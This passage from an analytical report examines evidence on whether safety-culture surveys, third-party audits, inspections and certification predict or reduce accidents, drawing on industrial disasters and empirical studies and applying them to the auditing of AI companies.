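In August 2001, after another plant had found dangerous cracks, the NRC asked operators of the most vulnerable reactors to inspect theirs by the end of the year or explain why they could safely wait. The inspection required a shutdown, and FirstEnergy wanted to wait for one it had already scheduled for the end of March 2002. The NRC drafted an order to close FirstEnergy's plant, then agreed to a date in mid-February. GAO could not tell from the NRC's records how the agency had justified the delay. The NRC's own estimate of the risk was above the level it generally accepted,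 and three engineering professors whom GAO consulted thought even that estimate was too low.

An audit of the firm could plausibly have found the problem earlier. An auditor could have traced one of the plant's recurring leaks through the maintenance records and asked why nobody had repaired it permanently. But the plant's internal assessors and resident government inspectors had already failed to connect the warning signs, so another auditor would have helped only by looking for different things.

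GAO recommended that the NRC develop a method for spotting early signs of deteriorating safety, including changes in an operator's approach to safety. The NRC refused, saying that getting directly involved in those parts of a company's operations would amount to managing the company. GAO replied that it was asking the NRC to analyse data, not to tell companies how to run their plants.

GAO's distinction is sound as far as it goes, since an auditor can report that repairs are taking longer without deciding who should do them. The NRC's worry is harder to dismiss if the regulator can close a plant over what it finds, because managers would then have a strong incentive to do whatever they thought the regulator wanted, and the regulator would share responsibility for the results. The same concern would apply if governments made an AI company's right to release models depend on an audit of its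 management.

### Boeing and the Titan submersible

A new flight-control system contributed to the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Kroll and colleagues describe how business pressure led Boeing to suppress safety work on the system. Boeing argued to regulators that a similar system had performed well in a military tanker, but the airliner's version differed in important ways that nobody had explained to pilots. The tanker system's good record became a reason not to examine the airliner's version, which resembles the abstraction errors that Brundage and colleagues describe.

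Congress responded in 2020 by ordering an expert review of Boeing's safety culture and of the arrangement under which some Boeing employees approve work on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The panel reviewed more than 4,000 pages of documents and seven surveys, interviewed over 250 people, and reported in February 2024. It found a disconnect between senior managers and other employees on safety culture. Employees doubted that they could report problems openly without retaliation. Boeing had reorganised its management to protect the employees who act for the FAA, but the panel thought managers could still punish them through their pay or layoff ranking.

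In January 2024, while the panel was finishing its work, a plug filling an unused doorway blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents, concluded in 2025 that the plug had left the factory without its four securing bolts. It blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and oversight of factory workers. It also criticised the FAA because its audits had not made Boeing correct repeated failures in its process for recording removed parts.

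Later that year the FAA proposed fines of $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. Among other things, it alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a colleague, who acted on the FAA's behalf, to approve an aircraft that did not meet the standards so that Boeing could deliver it on schedule. If the allegation is correct, the expert panel had identified a real and current danger. But its review of culture did not reveal that the bolts were missing, which would have required inspecting the aircraft or the factory's records. The Telos survey had similarly not singled out the tower at Texas City.

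OceanGate's Titan submersible imploded on its way to the Titanic in June 2023, killing all five people aboard, including the company's chief executive, Stockton Rush. The most important warning had come from an OceanGate employee. No independent body had certified the vessel, though it had reached the wreck safely on earlier expeditions. A US Coast Guard board of investigation held two weeks of public hearings, examined the wreckage and concluded in its 2025 report that the deaths were preventable.

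The board criticised the Titan's design and maintenance, and described a toxic workplace where the company used firings and threats of firing to discourage people from raising safety concerns. In 2018 OceanGate had fired its director of marine operations, David Lochridge, after he described his concerns about the vessel in an inspection report. He complained to the federal workplace safety agency, but the government did not stop the company. After a loud bang on a dive in 2022, the hull's sensors recorded a change that OceanGate did not investigate properly.

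An outside auditor could have found many of these problems without a survey, just by interviewing Lochridge. But OceanGate did not want an outside body to certify its vessel, and nobody made it accept one. The company would probably have stayed out of a voluntary audit system for the same reason.

### Judging firms by their accidents

Most inquiries begin because something has gone wrong, which limits what they can prove about causes. Suppose that 80% of refineries ignore their auditors. Inquiries into explosions at ten refineries would then find ignored audits at about eight of them, even if ignoring audits had no effect on the chance of an explosion. To learn whether it has an effect, investigators would also need to know how many refineries ignored their auditors and did not explode.

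Kroll and colleagues argue that the risks behind famous disasters were usually well known beforehand, but organisations failed to act on them. This may be true of the disasters they cite, but it doesn't show that neglecting a known risk usually leads to disaster, because nobody holds an inquiry when no disaster follows.

BP's records allow a rough comparison. In 2004, auditors who reviewed 35 audits from across the company found poor leadership and accountability in 28 business units, so this fault alone could hardly have predicted which unit would have the next catastrophe. Similarly, the Baker Panel found complacency about serious hazards at all five US refineries, although its members knew what had happened at Texas City when they judged the other four. Differences of degree may be more informative. The panel found an open and trusting atmosphere at the Cherry Point refinery, but not at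 Texas City, Toledo or Whiting. Texas City had also caused 45% of the refineries' process safety losses over five years. A fatal fire later broke out at Toledo, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's report on it cited Texas City as an earlier example, according to the Board's *Investigation Digest* (2025). The Toledo fire fits the panel's assessment, but one fire is very little evidence.

By the end of November 2001, inspections had found the more dangerous kind of crack in the lids of all but one of the other reactors from Davis-Besse's manufacturer, and a milder kind in the remaining one. Cracks were common, but a cavity like the one at Davis-Besse was unusual, which suggests that the plant's handling of leaks made a difference. Differences in the leaks themselves may also have contributed.

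Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. Eight days before the Texas City explosion, the refinery's safety plan warned that someone would probably be killed at the site within 12 to 18 months. But 23 workers had died there in the previous 30 years, an average of one every 16 months, so extending that average would have given much the same forecast. Workers told the Telos consultants that they feared a catastrophe, which was a more specific warning and so more useful.

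Investigators who search 30,000 documents after an explosion will naturally notice the ones that predicted it. They may pay less attention to reassuring reports, or to equally urgent warnings about equipment that never failed. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's investigators were also looking for organisational causes from the start, because the board had modelled its investigation on the inquiry into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, which blamed NASA's culture as much as the immediate technical cause.

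Still, hindsight cannot alter documents written before an accident. The Telos report existed in January 2005, so a survey and interviews could certainly uncover fear, understaffing and pressure for production at the Texas City refinery before it exploded. One case is also enough to disprove a general rule. Texas City showed that a refinery with a low injury rate can still explode, and Davis-Besse showed that a regulator can have a good opinion of an unsafe nuclear plant.

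Inquiries can also trace how an organisational fault led to a physical one. Managers at the Texas City refinery knew before the start-up that the tower's level gauge, a sight glass and a pressure valve were not working properly, but nobody repaired them. An investigator can find out how schedules and budgets led to the decision not to make repairs, and how that decision affected the operators who trusted the gauge. A statistical comparison of refineries would not reveal those steps.

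The responses to auditors' findings were less encouraging. BP received repeated warnings and mostly responded to the wrong problem, while OceanGate fired the person who had written the warning. Even the NRC was slow to act on its own findings. Its senior managers endorsed all but two of the task force's 51 recommendations, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force* page, but GAO found in 2004 that the agency still had more than half of its planned actions to carry out.

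Inquiries are also a skewed sample, because they follow accidents. If an audit persuades a company to repair a dangerous tower, there is no explosion and no inquiry, and few outsiders hear about it. Inquiries therefore make audits look less effective than they are, just as they can make common faults look more dangerous than they are. To find out whether firms with poor safety cultures have more accidents, researchers have to assess many firms before knowing which will have accidents, as some statistical studies of safety surveys have done.

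## Whether safety surveys predict accidents

Researchers who compare many workplaces usually give employees a questionnaire and match the answers with accident records. These questionnaires measure safety climate, although some researchers call it culture. Workplaces with worse scores tend to have somewhat more accidents. It is much less certain that the poor climate causes the accidents, because an accident also changes how staff answer.

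### From answers to a score

*The Shelf Life of a Safety Climate Assessment* (Bergman, Payne and colleagues, 2014) used a survey that a multinational chemical manufacturer gave its staff in 2007. Employees rated eight statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One was "My supervisor insists we wear our protective equipment even if it is uncomfortable." Another was about whether managers stayed strict on safety when work fell behind schedule. The researchers averaged each person's answers, then averaged those scores for each site.

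Both statements describe what managers do when safety requires giving something up. Questions about respondents' own virtues are less useful. In *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014) surveyed US nuclear plants on a seven-point scale. Most respondents strongly agreed with statements such as "It is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns", and scores on that theme had little relation to plant performance.

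Morrow and colleagues started with 110 statements and kept 60. They dropped statements that many people could not answer, that repeated others, or that had little connection with the rest. Using answers from half of the respondents, they grouped statements that people tended to answer similarly into nine themes, including management commitment and willingness to raise concerns. They then confirmed the grouping with the other half's answers.

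An average means little if the people at a site disagree. If half of them answer 1 and half answer 5, the average is 3, which nobody chose. Researchers therefore compare the spread of answers with the spread expected from random answers. On the usual index, 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. The median for the chemical sites was 0.93.

Sites must also differ from one another, but at the chemical company only about 2% of the variation in answers lay between sites. A survey can still detect such small differences if enough people respond. If a share *s* of the variation lies between groups and *n* people in each group respond, the reliability of a group's average is *ns* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*s*). A reliability of 1 means that a different sample of colleagues would give the same average, and researchers often want at least 0.70.

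Morrow and colleagues' published figures imply that *s* was about 6% for the overall score. With 46 respondents at a typical plant, the reliability was about 0.73. For a team of ten it would be only 0.37, so much of the difference between two such teams would be due to chance. Some themes were less reliable than the overall score. The published figures imply a reliability of only about 0.5 for willingness to raise concerns, which an auditor would particularly want to know about.

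A questionnaire can pass these checks and still measure the wrong thing. *Surveys of organizational culture and safety culture in nuclear power* describes a specialised "safety culture" scale that failed to distinguish between groups at a nuclear plant that should have differed. For *Safety Climate and Injuries* (2010), Beus, Payne and colleagues had four experts examine 29 questionnaires. Many included questions about something other than safety climate, most often how dangerous the job was. A roofer with an excellent manager may still say that roofing is risky. Such questions can make a survey look better at identifying unsafe workplaces than it is, because dangerous jobs cause more injuries regardless of who manages them.

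### How strong the link is

*Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) combined the results of 90 studies. Groups with better average survey scores tended to have fewer accidents and injuries, with a correlation of −0.39 (on a scale from −1 to 1) across 421 groups. For individuals, the correlation was only −0.14, based on more than 27,000 people. It may be weaker because one person rarely has an accident, and because personal quirks that affect one person's answers tend to cancel out in a group's average.

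Christian and colleagues had adjusted both figures upwards for measurement error. Without the adjustment they were −0.34 and −0.11, which are closer to what an auditor using real questionnaires could expect. *How Is Safety Climate Formed?* (He and colleagues, 2019) cites this analysis, the one by Beus and colleagues and a later one by Nahrgang and colleagues as evidence that climate robustly predicts safety outcomes.

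Group survey scores correlated more strongly with accidents taken from medical or official records (−0.42) than with accidents staff reported themselves (−0.21), though only two studies contributed to the second figure. This is evidence against the idea that the correlation comes only from gloomy employees giving their managers low marks and also remembering more accidents. Underreporting may hide part of the link, because a site where people are afraid to report injuries would have a poor safety climate and a misleadingly good record. Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit which suggested that employees leave up to two-thirds of workplace injuries unreported, partly for fear of punishment.

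Only 12 of the 90 studies followed workplaces over time. Beus and colleagues separated studies that counted injuries after the survey from those that counted injuries before it. A group's safety climate had a correlation of −0.24 with later injuries, based on 11 results covering 448 groups.

Suppose an auditor surveys 200 sites and splits them into a better-scoring half and a worse-scoring half. If scores had nothing to do with injuries, about 50 of the 100 sites in each half would later have more injuries than the median site. With a correlation of −0.24, about 58 in the worse half and 42 in the better half would (assuming that scores and injury rates follow a bell curve, which injury rates often don't). An auditor with many sites to inspect would therefore do better to start with the low scorers than to choose at random. But an auditor who declared every low scorer unsafe would be wrong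 about 42 of the 100, even if "unsafe" meant only having more injuries than the median site.

These studies mostly counted injuries to workers, which BP's managers had wrongly treated as a guide to the risk of an explosion. The nuclear study is more useful here because Morrow and colleagues also looked at how the plants ran. They had 2,876 usable responses from 63 sites, or 97% of the country's operating nuclear plants. They compared each site's average score from the summer of 2010 with 11 measures of performance for that year and the next. The table gives seven of these measures, with an asterisk for statistically significant correlations.

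| Measure of performance | Correlation with score, 2010 | Correlation with score, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned emergency shutdowns | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Safety complaints to the regulator | −0.21 | −0.36* |
| Level of extra oversight by the regulator | −0.23 | −0.30* |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27* | −0.45* |
| Rate of events caused by human error | −0.36* | −0.22 |
| Production lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31* |
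| Rate of staff accidents | 0.01 | −0.25 |

Of the 11 measures, 6 correlated significantly with the overall score in 2010 and 7 in 2011. Chance alone would produce about one significant correlation across both years. The accident rate was the only measure in the table that didn't correlate significantly in either year. At nuclear plants, then, climate survey scores seem to be more closely related to how people run the reactor than to how often people get hurt.

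Serious nuclear accidents are so rare that Morrow and colleagues had to use lesser events instead. Some of their measures also depend on inspectors' opinions, and an inspector who has heard that a plant has a bad atmosphere may look harder for faults there.

Hospitals offer a closer comparison for harm to outsiders. *Enhancing hospital safety* cites research by Singer and colleagues, who found fewer patient safety events in hospitals where staff, particularly frontline staff, reported a better safety climate. An auditor should therefore be wary of a survey that only managers have answered. *Enhancing hospital safety* also cautions that weaknesses in the existing studies leave it unclear whether a better safety climate causes the lower number of events.

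### Accidents also change the answers

After an explosion, employees are likely to think worse of their managers' attention to safety. A researcher who surveys them a month later and compares the scores with the past year's accidents will find a worse safety climate at the site that had the explosion, even if the climate there was ordinary before the explosion.

Many studies have this design. Beus and colleagues found 32 results for individual employees that compared people's answers with earlier injuries, and only one that compared them with later injuries. Most of the original researchers still treated the injuries as an outcome of the climate.

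A small effect of this kind can produce a correlation as large as those in the published studies. Suppose that many identical refineries each have a 20% chance of a serious accident every year, whatever their staff think. Their average scores on a five-point scale vary for unrelated reasons, with a standard deviation of 0.2, as at the chemical sites. An accident lowers a refinery's average by 0.15, as would happen if 15% of employees each gave it a score one point lower. The correlation between the scores and the previous year's accidents would then be about −0.29, even though climate had no effect on accidents.

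Beus and colleagues found the same figure, −0.29, for the correlation between past injuries and a group's later climate. This was slightly stronger than the −0.24 for climate and later injuries, but each estimate came from only about ten results and was too uncertain to show which direction matters more. An earlier analysis by Clarke found the opposite pattern, with −0.33 for later injuries and −0.22 for earlier ones. The two analyses are hard to compare because Clarke combined studies of individuals with studies of groups.

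In the imaginary refineries, counting only the accidents after the survey would remove the correlation. At real sites the correlation may remain, because the same hazards persist from year to year. Suppose some refineries have badly corroded pipes. They have accidents before the survey, which lower their scores, and more accidents after it, because the pipes are still corroded. The low scores would correctly predict further accidents, but managers who raised the scores without replacing the pipes would prevent none of them. A cut in the maintenance budget could also cause both low scores and accidents, by angering staff and letting equipment decay.

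Accidents can also improve a site's survey scores. If managers respond to a fire with new equipment and weeks of training, staff may conclude that the company now takes safety seriously. A site with a bad record would then score well, and the correlation between low scores and accidents would look weaker than it should.

An auditor deciding where to inspect first can use a survey that predicts accidents, whether safety climate causes them or merely reflects them. But a company that spends money on improving its climate to prevent accidents needs the causal claim to be true. Even for prediction, a survey is worth doing only if it adds information to the accident record, which the auditor can usually read for free.

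The chemical company's data suggest that a site's past record predicts incidents better than its climate score does, at least for minor incidents. The number of minor incidents at a site in the year before the survey had a correlation of 0.90 with the number in the year after, possibly in part because larger sites have more incidents. The correlation between the climate score and the number in the year after was −0.21.

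### Following workplaces over time

Bergman and colleagues made one of the more careful attempts to work out which comes first, safety climate or accidents. They used survey answers from 7,467 employees at 42 sites in 12 countries, and records of more than 14,000 incidents from the two years before and two years after the survey. They controlled for the hazards of each site's chemical process, its region and how long its staff had worked there, among other things. They did not control for a site's earlier incidents when predicting later ones, so persistent hazards could still explain some of their findings.

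They found that survey scores helped to predict minor incidents, such as small cuts or damage under $10,000, over the full two years. The scores helped to predict more serious incidents, such as broken bones or damage of up to $150,000, for only three months. The worst incidents, including deaths and permanent disabilities, were too few to analyse. Beus and colleagues had also found that climate predicted injuries less well when researchers counted them over a longer period.

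The three-month limit may not be exact. Bergman and colleagues had only 42 sites, so they set significance tests aside and counted any link that explained at least 1% of the differences between sites. In the first month, the climate score explained 1.8% of the differences in minor incidents. With so few sites, random numbers in place of the climate scores would explain about 2% on average, so a result near the threshold could easily be due to chance.

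The scores did not predict near misses or "learning events", which staff reported voluntarily so that others could learn from them. Bergman and colleagues had expected trouble with learning events, since a site might report many either because it is dangerous or because its staff are conscientious. In the two years after the survey, reports of learning events roughly tripled across the company while the more serious incidents became less common. An auditor who treated every report as a sign of danger would have concluded that the company was becoming much more dangerous.

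Other studies that followed workplaces over time give mixed results. Bergman and colleagues describe research by Neal and Griffin, who tracked work groups in a hospital for five years and measured their safety climate twice. Accidents in one year did not predict a group's later climate, which is evidence against the idea that accidents influence how people answer the surveys. But climate didn't consistently predict accidents either. Scores from the second year were related to accidents in the fifth year but not in the third or fourth, and it is hard to explain why a poor climate would take three years to affect accidents. According to Morrow and colleagues, how safely people behaved did predict accidents in the following year.

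Morrow and colleagues also cite a study by Zohar in which the climate of work groups at one manufacturer predicted minor injuries over the next five months. A study of 13 offshore oil and gas installations found correlations in the expected direction, but with so few installations they were not statistically significant.

Christian and colleagues tested a plausible explanation of how climate could prevent accidents, in which a good climate makes people more motivated to work safely and more knowledgeable about how to do so, they then behave more safely, and fewer accidents follow. The model fit the data acceptably, but multiplying the effects of each step gives an effect of climate on accidents of only about −0.10 for individuals. Because most of the data came from one-time surveys, the fit also cannot establish the direction of causation.

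An experiment would be more convincing. A company could choose half of its sites at random, train the supervisors there to put safety before schedules, and compare later accidents at the two sets of sites. Morrow and colleagues recommend an easier improvement, repeating both the survey and the performance measures over several years. They draw no causal conclusion from their single survey.

### What carries over to AI companies

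None of these studies covered an AI company. Morrow and colleagues say it is unknown whether their results hold outside nuclear power, and several features of AI companies make the question harder to answer.

Too few companies are developing frontier models for a statistical comparison of their scores and later incidents. If the true correlation were −0.24, researchers would need about 134 companies to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Even if it were −0.39, they would need about 49. Severe accidents would also be too rare for such a comparison, as they were at the chemical company, which had four years of records from 42 sites.

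Researchers could instead compare teams within a company. But many teams at an AI company are small, and a ten-person team's average is unreliable even if everyone answers honestly. They may not answer honestly, since a manager can often guess who wrote what in a team of five. An auditor could combine small teams into larger groups, but might then average a worried safety team with a contented product team.

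A survey of current staff misses people who have left. *Association between safety climate, safety participation, safety compliance, and occupational injuries*, a study of construction workers in Ethiopia, acknowledges that injured workers may have quit before the researchers arrived. At an AI company, the missing people may include those who were most unhappy about safety. If many of them leave, the company's average score could rise even though nothing has improved. Auditors could reduce the problem by also surveying people who left in the past year or two.

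The link between accidents and survey answers would probably also be different at an AI company. Refinery workers see the ambulance and may know the person in it. An engineer at an AI company may never hear about a user whom a chatbot harmed, so the harm would not affect the engineer's answers. This would reduce the problem of reverse causation, but staff would also know less about the risks that matter than nurses, for example, who see their patients. A survey at an AI company is more likely to be informative about things that staff witness themselves, such as whether managers postponed a launch after a failed test.

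The questions would need rewriting for an AI company, and it would be easy to repeat the old mistakes. Asking employees whether advanced AI is dangerous would measure their beliefs about the technology, so a company that recruited people worried about AI would score badly however well it was run. If asked whether they feel responsible for safety, most employees would probably agree strongly, as most respondents did at the nuclear plants. Questions about management look more promising. Of the themes that Beus and colleagues examined, management's commitment to safety was the most dependable predictor of later injuries, with a correlation of −0.30. Good scores on safety procedures went with slightly more injuries, but that result came from only four studies and could be due to chance.

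Even a well-designed questionnaire could give misleading results if a company needed a good score to release a model. Employees might be coached, and those with shares in the company would have a reason to answer generously. The correlations found in refineries and hospitals would then be a poor guide to how well the company's scores predict accidents.

A company could test a questionnaire on events less serious than accidents before relying on it. It could survey its teams and then count, over the next three months, how often each one skipped a required safety test or changed a filter without approval. To learn whether the survey predicted more than past lapses already did, it would have to compare teams that had skipped tests equally often before the survey. Someone outside the teams would need to do the counting, since a team that hid its lapses would otherwise appear the safest.

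## Whether audits and inspections change what firms do

BP received repeated alarming audits and repaired too little, but one company's record cannot show what audits usually achieve. Researchers have measured their effects at chemical and textile plants, garment factories and dangerous workplaces. In some studies, firms were chosen at random for a visit from an auditor or inspector. The research covers three separate questions: whether auditors report truthfully, whether certified firms are safer than others, and whether auditing a firm makes it safer. The answers can easily differ, because a firm may not act on an honest report, and a certified firm may have been safe long before it was certified.

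None of these researchers measured safety culture directly. They counted injuries, pollutants and broken rules.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to undergo a yearly audit by an outside firm. The auditors visit three times, measure pollutants in waste water and chimney gas, and report to the plant and the state regulator. Each plant used to choose and pay its own auditor. Formal safeguards included a limit of three consecutive years with the same audit firm and the threat of decertification for false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

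Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to the new system for two years.

| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chooses | Researchers assign an auditor at random |
| Payment | The plant pays a negotiated price | A central fund pays a flat 45,000 rupees |
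| Checks on the auditor | Very few | A second team repeats 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, pay ranges from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

Late in the second year, the second team also took readings at a sample of plants under the usual system. Auditors there had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but the second team found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particulate readings were just under the limit, compared with 19% of the second team's. Auditors had apparently been making up readings that would pass without attracting attention.

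Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it was not. Based on the published figures, and assuming auditors never reported a violation that did not exist, about 34% of the readings they passed under the usual system were violations, compared with about 8% under the new system.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new system, which could no longer choose, pay or replace their auditors. The improvement therefore did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

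Pollution fell too. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others, a reduction that Duflo and colleagues put at 28% in a later summary. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The size of the average effect depends on a few plants in the comparison group with extremely high readings. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the effect to 0.11 standard deviations, although the researchers had good reasons to think the high readings were genuine.

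The dirtiest plants probably responded most because an honest report was more likely to lead the regulator to penalize them. When its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened to close the plant or cut off its power in over 70% of cases. For plants less than 50% over the limit, it did so in under 10%.

Because Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, they could not say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when bonuses for accuracy began, which suggests the bonuses helped, but other things could have changed then too. The researchers also warned that the benefits might fade after two years if the second team began colluding with the auditors. Gujarat's government adopted the reforms in January 2015.

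### What makes factory auditors report more

Multinational companies often hire auditors to check whether their suppliers follow a code of conduct on working conditions. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) analysed nearly 17,000 such audits that one large auditing firm carried out at almost 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries. They compared audits of the same supplier, so lasting differences between suppliers could not explain the results.

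The average audit listed 6.5 violations. Auditors reported 8% fewer when the supplier or its agent, rather than the buyer, paid for the audit, and 4% fewer when the team included someone who had audited the factory before. Better-trained teams reported more violations, as did teams that included women.

The effect of payment was much smaller than the problem in Gujarat. Even when the factory paid, the auditors were examining it for a multinational buyer that might want to know the truth. The plants in Gujarat had no such buyer, and the regulator trusted the audits so little that it barely reviewed them.

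Unlike in Gujarat, nobody went back to the factories to check how many violations there really were. Short and colleagues can therefore show that the number of reported violations depends on who does the audit and who pays for it, but not how many violations auditors missed. For the same reason, it is hard to tell whether audits improved the factories. A supplier's fourth audit typically listed 2.8 fewer violations than its first, but managers may have corrected the problems or learned to hide them.

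An AI company's auditors need time to understand its computer systems and committees, which is a reason to keep the same people. But auditors who return every year may overlook problems that newcomers would notice, or become too friendly with the managers. A company could keep the same audit firm and replace some members of the team each year, though researchers would have to test whether that works.

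### Inspections assigned by lottery

Inspectors often visit a workplace because someone has just been hurt there, which makes their effect hard to measure. Injury rates tend to fall back after an unusually bad year whether or not anyone inspects, so simply comparing injuries before and after a visit would overstate the inspectors' effect.

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency chose some firms in dangerous industries at random for inspection, which gave researchers a way round this problem. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of the inspected firms with 409 similar firms that had been eligible for inspection but not chosen. In testimony to Congress under the same title, Levine (2012) reported that inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and their cost by 26%. The improvement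 seemed to last at least five years, and the researchers found no sign that inspections reduced jobs or sales.

The researchers counted injuries from insurance claims instead of the firms' own safety logs. Inspectors often tell firms to keep better logs, so recorded injuries can rise even as the workplace becomes safer. After regulators fined a few large manufacturers for poor record-keeping in the late 1980s, reported injury rates at very large plants more than doubled. An AI company's log could likewise show more incidents after an audit even if the company had become safer.

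A much larger study of a federal inspection programme found a smaller effect. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* describes how the same three researchers followed 13,251 workplaces with high injury rates that had entered a lottery for inspection between 2001 and 2010. Those chosen had 3% fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work in the year of the inspection and the three years after it. The result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07).

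The 3% figure understates the effect of an inspection, because only about 80% of the chosen workplaces were inspected, and so were 24% of those not chosen. Dividing 3% by the difference of 56 percentage points gives an effect of about 5% per inspection. A later paper on the programme, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), estimated that each inspection reduced serious injuries by 9%, or 2.4 injuries, over five years. It also calculated that the agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing workplaces better, and that simply inspecting those with the highest expected number of injuries would have prevented nearly as many.

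Together, these studies are good evidence that inspections can make workplaces somewhat safer. But the inspectors worked for government agencies that could penalise firms. An auditor invited in by an AI company would have less power and might achieve less. Also, the inspections probably prevented mostly ordinary injuries, the kind that BP had wrongly treated as a guide to the risk of an explosion.

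### Whether certified firms are safer

OHSAS 18001 was an international standard for managing workplace safety, and the basis for the current standard, ISO 45001. To be certified, a firm had to have certain procedures in place, but it didn't need a low accident rate. Certification is therefore the closest of these examples to an audit of an AI company's management system.

Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, matched certified American workplaces with similar uncertified ones. The certified workplaces had fewer injuries and illnesses to begin with, so a buyer who used the certificate to pick safer suppliers would have been right on average. By comparing how the two groups changed over time, the researchers estimated that certification itself reduced cases by 20%. A reduction of that size would mean, for example, that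 if cases fell from 100 to 90 at uncertified workplaces, they fell from 100 to 72 at certified ones, since 72 is 20% below 90.

This comparison removes fixed differences between the groups, but not differences in what they were about to do. A company might appoint a new safety director who replaces old machinery and also applies for a certificate. The new machinery would reduce injuries, but the reduction would be counted as an effect of the certificate.

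Levine described a similar problem in a US government scheme that recognises workplaces with good safety programmes. Members have fewer injuries than the average for their industry, but a low injury rate is also a condition of joining. Suppose 100 firms adopt the scheme's methods and they have no effect on injuries. Some firms' injuries will still fall by chance, and only those firms can join, so the members will appear to have improved. Anyone who judges audits of AI companies by the records of the companies that volunteer for them could make the same mistake.

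Evidence from Spain is less favourable to certification. *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019) used a national survey of 5,147 firms, of which 1,898 were certified. Certified firms had somewhat fewer minor and serious accidents per employee, but the differences were not statistically significant. Their rate of fatal accidents was more than ten times that of uncertified firms. Certification probably did not cause the higher rate, since firms in dangerous industries were more likely to seek it. But a customer who took the certificate as proof of a safe workplace would have been misled.

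The newest study concerns a voluntary safety-management programme that Ontario launched shortly before the COVID-19 pandemic. *Evaluating a new voluntary occupational health and safety management system program* (2026) compares 1,680 participating firms with similar non-participants over four years. Evidence that the programme reduced injuries overall was limited. Excluding COVID-19 cases, the rate of injuries that kept people off work fell by 19% more at participating manufacturers than at comparable firms, but the programme had no apparent benefit in construction, in healthcare or at small firms. Firms that progressed through the programme also did better, though perhaps because more committed firms were more likely to progress.

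Certification therefore seems to help some firms, but the evidence is weaker than for inspections because firms choose whether to get certified. The studies also provide little evidence on whether staff at certified firms felt freer to raise problems. A manager can prevent falls by introducing ladder inspections without becoming more willing to hear bad news.

### Rana Plaza

On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Auditors had checked at least two of the factories inside it for a programme run by European retailers. Their audits covered working conditions, such as hours, pay and fire precautions, but not the strength of the building.

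Paying those auditors from a central fund and checking their work would not have solved this problem. They could have answered every question on their list truthfully without reporting whether the floors would hold. An audit that covered the building would have needed a structural engineer. An auditor of management might have asked whether workers could refuse to enter a building they thought unsafe. Large cracks appeared in the walls the day before the collapse, and factory managers ordered people back to work the next morning.

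Audits can also fail because auditors do their job badly. According to Short and colleagues, auditors certified a Pakistani factory under a respected standard for working conditions only weeks before a fire there killed hundreds of workers in 2012. Locked emergency exits and barred windows, which clearly violated the standard, trapped some of them. Better-paid or better-supervised auditors might have reported the exits, because checking them was part of the job.

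Both disasters show that readers of an audit report need to know what the auditors were asked to examine. Brundage and colleagues recommend that every audit report state its scope, and a list of what the auditors did not examine would be just as useful. Neither disaster shows how often audits fail, for the same reason that accident inquiries cannot.

After the Rana Plaza factory collapse, many retailers agreed to a legally binding contract to pay for fire-safety and structural improvements at their suppliers' factories. They widened what they checked only after the disaster and intense public pressure.

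### Who pays and chooses the assessors of AI companies

AI companies mostly choose who assesses them. NPR reported that in late September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia pledged in writing, among other things, to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess their safety practices. The pledge was voluntary, and no law required such assessments. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms.

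Payment arrangements vary among AI evaluators. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has said that it takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, apart from free use of the companies' products. But it acknowledged that this free use, together with its work on unreleased models, gives it a reason to stay on friendly terms with the companies. A company could punish an unwelcome report by refusing access to its next model, much as a plant in Gujarat could hire a different auditor the following year. Having a third party pay evaluators would not remove that threat unless a third party also controlled access to the models.

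Other assessors have commercial ties to the companies they assess. In mid-September 2026 Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company. Accenture had a separate deal to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses. NPR found that the two companies' press releases did not address the possible conflict of interest. American law already restricts what else financial auditors may sell to the companies they audit, because an auditor may go easy on a valuable customer.

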